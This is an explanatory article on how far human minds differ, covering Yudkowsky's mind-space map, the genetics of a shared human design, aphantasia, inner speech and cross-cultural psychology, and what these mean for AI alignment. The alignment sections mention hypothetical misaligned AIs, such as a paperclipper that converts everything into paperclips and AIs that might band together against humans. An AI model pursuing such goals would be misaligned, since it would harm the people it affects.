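# Is human mind space narrow? How much people differ in cognition and values, and what that implies for AI alignment

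## The claim that all human minds fit in a tiny dot

Mind space is the set of all possible minds, which writers on artificial intelligence picture as a space where similar minds lie close together. Human mind space is the region that actual human minds occupy. In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a map of mind space on which all of humanity fits in a tiny dot. Much of the later argument about the dangers of AI starts from this claim. Yudkowsky reasoned that if human minds are so close together, a lifetime's experience of other people is very little help in predicting what an artificial mind would want or do.

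On the map, an ellipse of transhuman minds surrounds the human dot. These minds may be far cleverer than any human, but people would still recognise them as people. A wider volume around the ellipse holds posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds in general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. Yudkowsky then set the whole sphere inside a larger space of optimisation processes, which steer the world towards some outcomes whether or not anybody would call them minds. Natural selection is at the bottom of that outer space, since it produces eyes and wings without thinking.

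Yudkowsky's map has no axes or scale, and nobody has measured the regions it shows. He sorted the inner regions by their kinship with humans, such as whether people would call a mind a person or whether a person could turn into it, rather than by counting differences. He thought the dot was small because a sexually reproducing species cannot easily maintain complicated mental machinery that only some of its members possess. He had made that genetic argument a day earlier in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where he concluded that humans "must all be very nearly clones". His reason for making the sphere large was that there are astronomically many ways to specify a mind.

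He concluded that most questions about what AIs will do have no single answer until somebody specifies the design, because "AI" covers everything outside the human dot. *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement on the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that people tend to imagine AIs as a foreign tribe living across the river and ask what its peculiar customs are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into an academic journal with *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the television comedian Benny Hill. He argued that their personalities seem very different because we judge by the people we know. If the two brains were laid side by side, an observer might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope they would seem even more alike, with the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and chemical messengers. LessWrong,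 the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, has an entry on mind design space that lists what anyone can safely assume about a stranger, namely that they feel happiness, sadness and anger, can see and hear, and have a language. None of these assumptions is safe for an alien or an AI.

### Older versions of the idea

Long before the debate about AI, anthropologists argued that all humans share a common mind, an idea they called the psychic unity of mankind. Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German scholar who helped found ethnography, held that people everywhere share a stock of elementary ideas, which each society develops in its own way. He influenced Franz Boas, whose 1911 book attacked the racial theories of the day and their claim that some peoples have inferior minds. LessWrong equates psychic unity with Yudkowsky's "psychological unity of humankind", the thesis that all humans share the same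 basic mental machinery.

Bastian and Boas compared peoples with one another and concluded that no human group stands apart from the rest. Yudkowsky instead uses the doctrine to compare humans as a whole with machines. Boas was also the source of cultural relativism, the view that one must understand a culture's values in that culture's own terms. He saw no conflict between a shared mental endowment and deep differences in what people care about.

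The spatial picture comes from a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, "The structure of the space of possible minds". Sloman wanted to get rid of the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. According to the science writer Philip Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length, Sloman proposed to classify systems by what they can and cannot do, beginning with devices as simple as thermostats. He expected the space of minds to have many gaps, rather than form a smooth spectrum or split into two halves. His list of differences between minds began with those between individual adults, then went on to children, cultures, animals and machines, and he did not group all humans together in a dot.

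Later writers have mostly enlarged the space. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) used Sloman's phrase to cover Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equated minds with software and argued that there are infinitely many of them. On that definition, it is almost trivially true that humans occupy a tiny part of the space, because any finite population is a vanishing share of an infinite set, however much its members disagree.

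### How developers make current AI systems

Yudkowsky's map was motivated by a worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct acceptable to the people it affects. In 2008 nobody knew what sort of program a powerful AI would be, and the map did not assume any particular way of building one. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, which developers adjust in two stages.

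In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of data, mostly text written by people, and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's settings to make the right continuation more probable next time. Predicting human writing well requires a lot of information about what people know, want and say to one another, and the settings come to encode some of it. The trained network can continue almost any text, whether it is a sermon or a threat.

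Post-training narrows this down to the behaviour the developers want. They may give the network examples of good answers to imitate. They may also have people or another AI system score its answers, then adjust its settings to make high-scoring answers more frequent. This training by reward is called reinforcement learning.

A mind produced by this process would have a connection to human minds that the 2008 map does not show. People disagree about how much that connection matters. A system might adopt human values from human text, or it might only learn what they are, as a historian can know the values of the Aztecs without sharing them.

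### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call human mind space narrow may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

People who call human mind space narrow may mean that it is small compared with the set of all possible minds. Yudkowsky's dot depicts this narrowness by comparison, and Bostrom had it in mind when he compared Arendt and Hill. It depends heavily on what else is in the set, since humans look much more alike next to every conceivable program than next to other apes.

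They may mean that human minds vary in few independent ways. A mountain road twists through three dimensions, but a single number, the distance from its start, locates a car on it, so the road has an intrinsic dimension of one. Human minds would be narrow in dimension if a handful of traits accounted for most of the differences between people, even if the people at the two ends of a trait were very far apart. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, brought this idea into the debate as a criticism of the sphere. He pointed out that real data with many coordinates almost never fill a ball. They gather along thin, tangled strands with large empty regions between them, so the volume of the surrounding space is a bad guide to how similar two points in it are.

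Or they may mean that people differ too little for it to matter which of them holds power. This meaning, narrowness in consequence, matters most to anyone deciding whom or what to trust, and it does not follow from narrowness by comparison. Bostrom conceded in a footnote to his example of two brains that differences that look small to the eye can profoundly affect how a brain works. Z. M. Davis, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay about psychological unity, made a similar point that people may be virtually alike compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously from a human point of view.

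Suppose a town has to vote on whether to flood a nearby valley for a reservoir. The townspeople share a language, a school and a brain design. They grieve and hope in much the same way, and each side understands what the other is afraid of losing. Compared with an octopus or a chess program, they are nearly identical. Yet half of them would flood the valley and half would save it, so if the town picked one resident at random to decide, the valley's fate would depend on who was picked. The townspeople's minds span a narrow range compared with other kinds of minds, but the differences within that range have large consequences. The range may well be narrow in dimension too, since a single number, how much a resident cares about the valley relative to the water, might be enough to predict every vote.

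### Four positions on what follows for AI

Yudkowsky holds that humans are alike and that an AI will probably fall outside the region they share. In a 2023 podcast interview, which Pope quotes, he compared humans to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different paint. Bostrom similarly argued that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, offspring or reputation, although even an alien might if it had evolved. He thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay than one with human-like values. He allowed an exception for a digital mind made by copying a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case for expecting catastrophe in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that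 the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

Others accept that humans have a great deal in common and expect an AI trained on human data to be similar to them. One is Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent. He thinks few learning processes can produce a powerful mind under real conditions, and that engineers who were only looking for something that handled language well arrived at one resembling the brain's, with a great deal of prediction and a little reward. The training data also make AI more humanlike, because they come mostly from human writing. But Pope thinks human minds are spread quite broadly through the region of minds that engineers might soon build, rather than being near-clones, because people's lives, which are their training data, differ so much.

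On the bleakest view, human values differ so much that giving even another person unlimited power would be unsafe. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sets out this view without adopting it. The view extends Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" thesis, which holds that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values produces a future of almost no worth. The standard example is the paperclipper, an imaginary AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips. Carlsmith asked why the thesis should apply only to machines. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which one perfect experience repeats forever, or in which people live blissfully in a simulation. Yudkowsky has described both futures as having lost what made them valuable. By that standard, these friends are paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky, unless he and they would agree after learning more and thinking longer.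 Carlsmith called such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended. He also said that Yudkowsky does not accept the bleak view, and that he himself expects a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

The remaining position is that humans differ widely and get along anyway, so an AI need not match anyone's values exactly. One participant defended it in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong thread about Carlsmith's essay. The commenter observed that every birth adds a person with somewhat different values, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. Law and trade let largely selfish people benefit from one another, and they might do the same for people and AIs, provided that the AIs were not warlike, were part of human culture and did not form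 a natural coalition against humans. The commenter had little faith in human values and thought it very unlikely that people would converge on reflection, and so agreed with most of the bleak view's claims about people. But the commenter was imagining billions of agents, none strong enough to stop bargaining with the rest, rather than the bleak view's single agent with control of the whole future.

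## Why genetics suggests a shared human design

The genetic argument behind Yudkowsky's small dot concerns narrowness by comparison, and it is older than the debate about AI. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, presented it to personality psychologists in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They asked how people could share one human nature when almost everyone has a unique set of genes. Their answer depends on complex adaptations, which are evolved traits, such as the eye, that need many genes working together.

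They compared an organism to a car engine. The colour of a hose doesn't affect the engine, and a slightly worn part only makes it run slightly worse. But a radical redesign of one part will stop it, unless somebody redesigns the connecting parts at the same time. Engineers can do that, but random mutations almost never produce several matching changes at once. Evolution therefore proceeds by small changes to a design that already works, and the parts have to stay compatible in every body that sexual reproduction produces.

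Human organs fit this picture. Nearly everyone has two lungs, a stomach and a pancreas, connected in the same way, although no two stomachs have exactly the same size and shape. Tooby and Cosmides saw no reason to think that evolution had built the mind differently. They also pointed to the failures of early AI, which suggested that even moving half a dozen blocks around required complex built-in procedures. This evidence is weaker now that neural networks have learned far harder skills from data. If human brains also learn much of what they do, as Pope believes, then genes specify less of the mind than Tooby and Cosmides supposed. But the equipment for learning would still be a complex adaptation, so the argument would still apply to it.

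### Six genes at 10 per cent

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* starts with how a complex adaptation evolves. Suppose gene B helps people only if they also have gene A. While A is rare, most people with B get no benefit from it, so selection hardly favours it. Once nearly everyone has A, B helps almost everyone who carries it and can spread, and then a gene C that depends on both can follow. Each gene's environment includes the other genes in the population, and Yudkowsky compared a gene like B to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold.

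He then imagined an adaptation with six interdependent parts, each requiring a different gene that 10 per cent of people have. If the genes occur independently of one another, a person's chance of having all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million.

The result depends on what the 10 per cent refers to. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and geneticists usually measure how common an allele (one version of a gene) is by its share of that gene's copies in the population. If an allele makes up 10 per cent of the copies, 81 per cent of people (0.9 × 0.9) don't carry it and 19 per cent have at least one copy. If the adaptation needs only one copy of each of the six alleles, the chance of having all six is 0.19⁶, about one in 21,000. If it needs two copies of each, the chance is one in a trillion. On any of these readings, the complete adaptation is so rare that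 its benefits barely affect how fast the individual genes spread.

Reproduction then breaks up the few complete sets. If someone with a single copy of each of the six alleles has children with a partner picked at random from a population where each allele makes up 10 per cent of the copies, a child misses a given allele only when neither parent passes it on. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the child has the allele with probability 0.55. The chance of getting all six is 0.55⁶, about one in 36. If the descendants keep choosing partners at random, about one grandchild in 390 has the full set, and about one great-grandchild in 2,100. A few generations later, the descendants' chances are close to everyone else's.

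The odds change completely when the genes are common, and how common they must be depends on how many the adaptation needs:

| Share of people who have each gene | Chance of having all 6 | Chance of having all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 190 |
| 99% | 94% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |

Tooby and Cosmides noted that even bacteria have sets of more than 50 genes that must act together, and they put the number behind the human female reproductive system in the thousands. An adaptation that needs so many genes can work reliably only if nearly everyone has nearly all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that comic-book mutants like the X-Men, with elaborate powers that other people lack, cannot exist. He also argued that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a village idiot, apart from a lucky collection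 of small improvements, and that each of his children would have inherited about half of these.

### Genes can spread before their partners are common

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that B can spread before nearly everyone has A. If 20 per cent of people have A, and B does no harm without it, B still has a fifth of its full advantage. If people with both genes leave 5 per cent more offspring, B's average advantage is 1 per cent, which is about as strong as much of the selection that geneticists have measured in ancient human DNA. A new mutation's chance of surviving its first generations and spreading is roughly twice its advantage, so B's chance is about 2 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if everyone had A. Because mutations recur, 2 per cent is often enough. B could spread even if it slightly harmed people without A, as long as it reduced their offspring by less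 than 1.25 per cent.

The commenter was right about pairs of genes, and Yudkowsky's "nearly universal" is too strong for them. At any time, some people may well have a useful trait that depends on two or three genes and that others lack. But the objection weakens quickly as the number of genes grows. If B needs five other genes, each present in 20 per cent of people, it helps only one carrier in 3,125. The spread of B also makes A more useful, so each tends to help the other spread to everyone, and the combination is limited to some people only temporarily.

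### Several types in one population

Selection can maintain a stable mixture of variants when rare variants do better than common ones. This is a form of frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is. In the standard example, from game theory, hawks fight over food until one of them is injured, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the food adds 2 units of reproductive success and an injury subtracts 10. Two hawks who meet get an average of −4 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove with nothing, and two doves get 1 each. Hawks do better than doves when they make up less than a fifth of the population and worse when they make up more, so the population settles at one-fifth hawks and neither strategy dies out.

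Tooby and Cosmides accepted that such mixtures exist, but argued that separate sets of genes could not produce them if each strategy were complicated. Interbreeding would scramble the sets, and most of the young would be part hawk and part dove. They concluded that everyone must carry the genes for both strategies, and that a simple switch determines which one develops. The switch may be a single gene, such as the one on the Y chromosome that starts male development in mammals, or a cue from the environment, such as the temperature of an alligator's egg. They expected cues to be more common for behaviour, because an animal that responds to its circumstances can avoid being aggressive where aggression is punished.

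The rule about scrambling has exceptions. In the ruff, a wading bird, a reversed stretch of chromosome keeps about a hundred genes together and produces distinct kinds of male. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no human case in which even 20 interacting genes had stayed linked like this.

Their answer preserves the claim that the genes are universal, but it weakens the inference from genes to minds. A queen ant and a worker can have the same genes and still look and behave like different species, because diet decides which one a larva becomes. Shared genes guarantee only that all individuals start with the same instructions, and different individuals may follow different parts of them. Whether humans come in types is therefore an empirical question, and Tooby and Cosmides found no evidence of sharply separate types apart from age and sex.

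Yudkowsky allowed sex as the only exception to psychological unity. Men and women could have different emotional make-ups where selection pulled them in opposite directions, since neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Otherwise, changes that selection favoured in one sex would appear in both, which is why men have nipples. A commenter replied that the exception is too narrow because a single sex can contain two elaborate strategies. For example, some male giant Australian cuttlefish disguise themselves as females to get past larger rivals.

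Dean (2012) argued in *Evolution and Moral Diversity* that frequency-dependent selection shaped human morality. In his view, no single temperament would have worked best in every social setting our ancestors lived in, so evolution kept a stable mix of psychological types, each inclined towards particular moral attitudes. This would explain why some moral disagreements within a culture are hard to settle, since the people involved have inherited different dispositions.

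Genomic data allow a partial test. Geneticists can compare the genomes of very many people and look for variants that go with a trait. Frequency-dependent selection that protects rare variants is one kind of balancing selection, which keeps alternative variants in a population for a long time. Purifying selection removes harmful variants and tends to remove the most harmful ones fastest, so variants with large effects should be rare and young. In 2016, *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* concluded that the evidence on most personality traits was consistent with balancing selection. But when Brendan Zietsch reviewed the genomic findings for evolutionary social scientists in 2024, he found signs of purifying selection throughout complex traits, strong evidence that balancing selection had not substantially shaped them, and no evidence that it had. On his reading, people differ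 genetically in these traits mainly because mutation keeps supplying new variants while selection and chance keep removing them.

Zietsch's conclusion agrees with Tooby and Cosmides's 1990 prediction that most inherited differences in personality would be noise with no function of their own, but it casts doubt on their explanation for much of that noise. They attributed it to parasites, which adapt to the most common proteins in a population and so give an advantage to people with rare ones. They compared people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone, so that termites from the first cannot eat the other two. Selection for rare proteins is a kind of balancing selection. If Zietsch is right, balancing selection explains little of the variation in personality, and harmful or neutral mutations explain more.

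Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?*, accepted that purifying selection is everywhere but denied that the data show inherited differences to be useless. He argued that tests for balancing selection are much less informative than researchers often assume, and that the same genetic pattern could arise in a population where some differences are adaptive. Dean's mix of moral types therefore remains possible, though the genomic tests provide no evidence for it. Even if Dean is right, the types would have to differ by a switch, a cue or a sum of small genetic effects, because a separate many-gene design for each type would be scrambled, as it would be for the hawks and doves.

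### One design with many settings

Small genetic effects can add up to large differences between people without giving anyone a new mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides imagined that all humans have the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but that genes vary the point at which it switches on, so some people become aggressive more easily. That difference would be heritable, meaning that genetic differences between people accounted for some of it, but the mechanism itself would not be. Similarly, genes specify that humans have two legs, but the heritability of leg number is about zero because almost nobody is born with a different number. Heritable differences in values are therefore compatible with a shared design.

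In a simple model, 1,000 genes affect how easily people become angry. Each gene has two equally common alleles, one of which raises the trait by the same tiny amount as the raising allele of any other gene. A person has two copies of each gene, or 2,000 in all, and on average 1,000 of them are the raising kind. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is about 22. Someone calmer than roughly 98 per cent of the population therefore has about 955 raising copies, and someone angrier than roughly 98 per cent has about 1,045. Their totals differ by only 90 out of 2,000, even though they are near opposite ends of the human range. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the alleles without destroying this kind of variation, because each allele has its effect whether or not the others are present.

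Tooby and Cosmides compared the result to everybody starting out identical and then receiving 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places in the brain, along with a few larger ones. They expected the small lesions to vary tastes, talents, memory, activity levels and much else. The larger ones stand for mutations that damage a mechanism outright, and Yudkowsky also made an exception for these. A commenter on his essay pointed out that, with this much variation, the shared design is little help in predicting behaviour. If nearly everyone can feel pity, but the amount varies enormously and a psychopath may feel none, then knowing that pity is universal does not tell you how much to expect from a particular person.

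### Recent selection and claims about human populations

If settings can vary between individuals, selection might also have shifted their averages differently in different places. The physicist Gregory Cochran and the anthropologist Henry Harpending argued for this in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), which LessWrong members debated at length in 2010 as a challenge to psychological unity. Cochran and Harpending admitted that 50,000 years was probably too short for new complex adaptations, but claimed that farming and larger populations had made recent evolution about 100 times faster than its long-term rate. They also claimed that populations probably differed slightly in their minds as well as in traits such as the ability to digest milk.

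Tooby and Cosmides had relied on the finding that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between "races". Cochran and Harpending replied that about 70 per cent of the genetic variation in dogs also lies within breeds, although Great Danes and Chihuahuas are plainly different. They are right that the 85 per cent figure cannot rule out group differences in a trait, because many small genetic differences that push a trait in the same direction can separate two groups that overlap at every gene. However, dog breeds came from intense, deliberate breeding for particular traits, and the comparison gives no evidence that anything similar happened to human minds.

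Geneticists have disputed both the mechanism and the conclusion. The book treated hundreds of gene variants as partway through a sweep, in which selection spreads a new mutation to everyone in a population. Other studies found that completed sweeps were rare over most of human evolution. They also found only a handful of variants that everyone in one population has and everyone in another lacks, hardly more than chance would produce. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) argues that genetic data refute the division of humanity into racial subpopulations, and that research on how genes and culture evolve together has never supported claims of ubiquitous genetic differences between races.

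Ancient DNA has since confirmed that recent selection was widespread, at least in West Eurasia. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each of 9.7 million variants had grown steadily more or less common beyond what migration and ancestry would predict. They found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99 per cent probability of such selection, and estimated that the true number was at least 3,800. At the typical strength of selection they measured outside the main immune region, a favoured variant could rise from 5 per cent of copies to about half in 10,000 years.

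Most of this selection looks like adjustment of an existing design. About a third of the favoured alleles were the original human version of the gene, and another third were far older than the selection acting on them, so selection was often changing the frequency of variants that people already had. Selection also changed direction. One allele that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent, then fell to about 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years. Such reversals help explain why so much selection left so few absolute differences between populations. Steady selection in one direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of changes in allele frequency. Its strongest effects were concentrated in genes for blood and immunity, with no such concentration in genes for mental and psychiatric traits.

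For traits that depend on many genes, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. Over 10,000 years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 of a standard deviation, and the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by the same amount. In the model of anger above, for a shift that large, the average person would need only about 17 more anger-raising copies out of 2,000.

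It is hard to say how such a shift affected people's minds. The scores come from modern industrial societies, and we have no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age. The variants behind the rise also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on something else. Differences in ancestry can also create false trends. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains that the problem is especially bad for traits tied to education and social status, because groups with different ancestry often live in different conditions. When Akbari and colleagues ran a simple test on height, they found an apparently overwhelming trend, which vanished once they corrected for ancestry. Their result for years of schooling survived that correction, and it reappeared when they used data from East Asia and, more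 weakly, comparisons within families. But it shows change over time in one region, and doesn't measure how today's populations differ psychologically.

### The same machinery can produce opposed aims

The genetic argument holds up only as a claim about mental mechanisms. When a mechanism needs many genes to work together, nearly all humans inherit the instructions for it. This is good evidence that human minds span a narrow range compared with possible machine minds, since a machine need not have any of those mechanisms. It does not show that the mechanisms have the same settings in different people, or that people share values.

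People who inherit the same mechanism can still differ, because it responds to what happens to each of them. Tooby and Cosmides, who believed that everyone inherits the machinery of sexual jealousy, expected it to stay active for years in a woman who knows her husband is having an affair, and perhaps never to start in a woman whose partner is faithful. The two women would differ in lasting ways without any relevant difference in their genes. Culture adds more differences. Yudkowsky told a commenter that his rule does not apply to ideas or artefacts, because people can change many parts of them at once. For example, the founders of a religion can change its god, laws and diet in one generation, and the shuffling of genes in reproduction will not break up the combination.

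Shared psychological machinery can even cause conflict, because many human motives refer to the person who has them. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if evolution made everyone promote their own interests, there may be few outcomes that all humans want. Two soldiers in opposing armies may have an equally strong capacity for loyalty, but each wants the other's army to lose.

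## How much perception, reasoning and inner experience vary

Two people can inherit the same mental mechanisms and use them so differently that one has an experience throughout the day that the other has never had. Psychologists have measured such differences between individuals and between cultures, and their findings bear mainly on narrowness in consequence. If one person thinks in pictures and another does not, the difference matters most when it changes what they notice, conclude or can do.

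### People who cannot form mental images

Around 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked 100 intellectuals to picture the table where they had eaten breakfast that morning. Some described images as clear as the real scene, others had only dim ones, and a few had none. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named the absence of mental images aphantasia.

Researchers usually measure visual imagery with a questionnaire. It asks people to imagine 16 things, such as the contours of a friend's face, and to rate each image from 1 (no image, only knowing that they are thinking of the object) to 5 (as vivid as normal sight). In *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 9,063 people. Of these, 0.9 per cent had no imagery for any item, 3.3 per cent had mostly vague or dim imagery,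 89.7 per cent were in the typical range, and 6.1 per cent had images about as vivid as sight. The share with no imagery is less certain than the others. In *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery*, only two of 2,871 people in Japan gave every item the lowest rating. But 3.7 per cent had absent or dim imagery, close to the 3.9 per cent that an earlier study found in Britain and the United States.

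People may use the same words for different experiences, so psychologists have looked for tests that don't rely on people's ratings of their own mental imagery. In one test, coloured glasses show a red pattern to one eye and a blue pattern to the other. The viewer usually sees one pattern at a time, and people who have just spent six seconds imagining the red one are more likely to see it. In several studies, imagining a pattern had little or no effect on what people with aphantasia saw.

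The other test uses the pupil, which shrinks in bright light. For *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (2022), Kay, Keogh and colleagues showed people bright or dark triangles for five seconds, waited eight seconds for after-images to fade, and then asked them to imagine the triangles on a grey screen. Among 42 people with ordinary imagery, pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The pupils of 18 people with aphantasia reacted normally to the real triangles, but the researchers detected no reaction to the imagined ones. Their pupils did widen, a common sign of mental effort, when they were asked to imagine four triangles instead of one, so they were probably not ignoring the instructions.

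These tests are better at separating groups than at diagnosing individuals. Four of the 42 people with ordinary imagery also showed no pupil effect, and Kay and colleagues had chosen the 18 people with aphantasia partly for their low scores on the test with coloured glasses. *Why indecisive trials matter* (Monzel, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) reports that among 111 people who took that test, the usual score accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their questionnaire ratings. A better scoring method raised this to 9 per cent. Some researchers also suspect that some people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them. The pupil results are evidence against this for the group as a whole, but they don't rule it out for every member.

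People with aphantasia do surprisingly well on many tasks that seem to need a mental picture. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) examined 65 studies. People with aphantasia did as well as others on simple tests that required remembering an image for a few seconds, although some did worse when they had to remember very fine differences. On mental rotation tasks, which require deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they were slower but at least as accurate.

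A man known as MX, who suddenly lost his mental imagery, shows how this is possible. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a task in which he and ten other people of similar age and occupation compared two objects, one turned relative to the other. The other people took longer to answer the further the object had been turned, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. MX's times hardly changed between 40 and 160 degrees, and he was as accurate as the others. He said he compared the angles of the two objects.

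According to *Missing images*, several studies have found that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as sights. One participant quoted in *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* had almost no memory of their wedding or their children's births. No alternative strategy seems to make up for this loss.

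### People with little inner speech

Many psychologists have assumed that everyone has an inner voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) gave four tasks to 46 people who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. They selected both groups from 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire about their thinking, which asked, for example, whether they thought about problems by holding a conversation with themselves.

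The people with little inner speech did worse on two of the tasks. In the first, they had to remember five written words in order, and put an average of 3.7 in the right place when the words did not sound or look alike, compared with 4.2 for the other group. In the second, they looked at two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. They judged 84 per cent of such pairs correctly, compared with 92 per cent for the other group, but were not reliably slower.

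On both tasks, the gap disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud, so speech seems to help whether it is silent or spoken. However, the subgroups were small. Only 13 people with little inner speech talked aloud in the memory task.

The groups did equally well on the other two tasks. In one, participants alternated between adding 3 to a number and subtracting 3, sometimes without a cue for which came next. Earlier experiments had suggested that people manage this by talking to themselves. The University of Copenhagen (2024), where Nedergaard works, reports that some participants instead tapped with the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for another. In the other task, participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Everyone was slower to tell apart two different dogs than a dog and a cat, and inner speech made no difference to this.

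Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on their paper, accepts the differences in performance but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. The objection is fair, because many people in the low group reported some inner speech. The experiments support the claim that people vary widely in how much inner speech they have, but leave open whether anyone has none.

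### Why such differences go unnoticed

In *Generalizing From One Example*, a 2009 essay on LessWrong, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a nineteenth-century debate about whether people really saw pictures in their minds or only spoke as if they did. Galton's surveys showed that some people did and some did not. Each side had assumed that everyone was like them and had explained away the other side's reports. Alexander called this assumption the typical mind fallacy, a name he took from a former professor, David Berman.

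Alexander gave an example from his own life. He could not work or sleep through noise, and a noisy housemate told him to relax about it. She couldn't stand mess, and he told her to relax about that. It did not occur to him then that tidiness might be as necessary to her as quiet was to him. Each knew what the other was asking for, but judged how much it mattered by imagining how they themselves would feel.

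Nedergaard and Lupyan found modest evidence of the same habit. Participants with more inner speech gave higher estimates of the share of other people who think in conversations with themselves. The correlation was about 0.26, so people's own experience was far from the only influence on their guesses. The differences are also hard to notice because people compensate for them, so a teacher who sees two pupils give the right answer has no reason to ask whether one of them pictured it.

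Bostrom's comparison of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill suggests the opposite error, that people exaggerate how much others differ. People can make both errors at once, because they pay close attention to visible differences in manner and opinion but tend to assume that the parts of another mind they can't see are like their own. The impression that all humans are much the same inside is therefore weak evidence that they are, since people would have it even if it were false.

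### Psychology's narrow samples

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) argued that psychologists had generalised from their own societies, which it called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It estimated that 96 per cent of the people in psychological studies came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population, and many of them were university students. The paper compared industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with others, Americans with other Westerners, and American students with less educated Americans. It found differences in every comparison, and WEIRD participants were often at one end of the range. Some of the evidence came from economic games and so concerns values, but much of it concerns perception and reasoning.

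One example is how people think about space. In experiments by the linguist Stephen Levinson and colleagues, people memorised a row of toy animals on a table, then turned around and laid out the same row on another table. Dutch speakers usually kept the animals in the same order from left to right. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, usually kept them in the same compass order, which reversed left and right. But "the same" row could reasonably mean either. When Peggy Li and colleagues (2011) gave Tzeltal speakers tasks with only one right answer, the Tzeltal speakers reasoned well from left and right. The two groups differed more in which method they preferred than in which they could use.

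### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Henrich and his co-authors' most striking example was a drawing of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has fins that open outwards, which makes it look longer to many people. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed versions of it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 cultures. For American students, the line with arrowheads had to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal. San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa hardly saw the illusion.

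Segall and colleagues proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and buildings learn to see certain angles as near or far corners, and that their visual systems adjust apparent length to match. If this is right, even a basic part of vision depends on culture, and the illusion would be unusual in human history, since most people have lived without square rooms.

*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) argues that this account is almost certainly wrong. In experiments it cites, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish were then shown the illusion, they chose the line that looks longer to people, although they had grown up in a tank with only gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys are also susceptible. People feel the illusion by touch as well. Blindfolded participants who traced raised lines with a finger needed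 one line to be 30 per cent longer before the two felt equal, compared with 28 per cent by sight.

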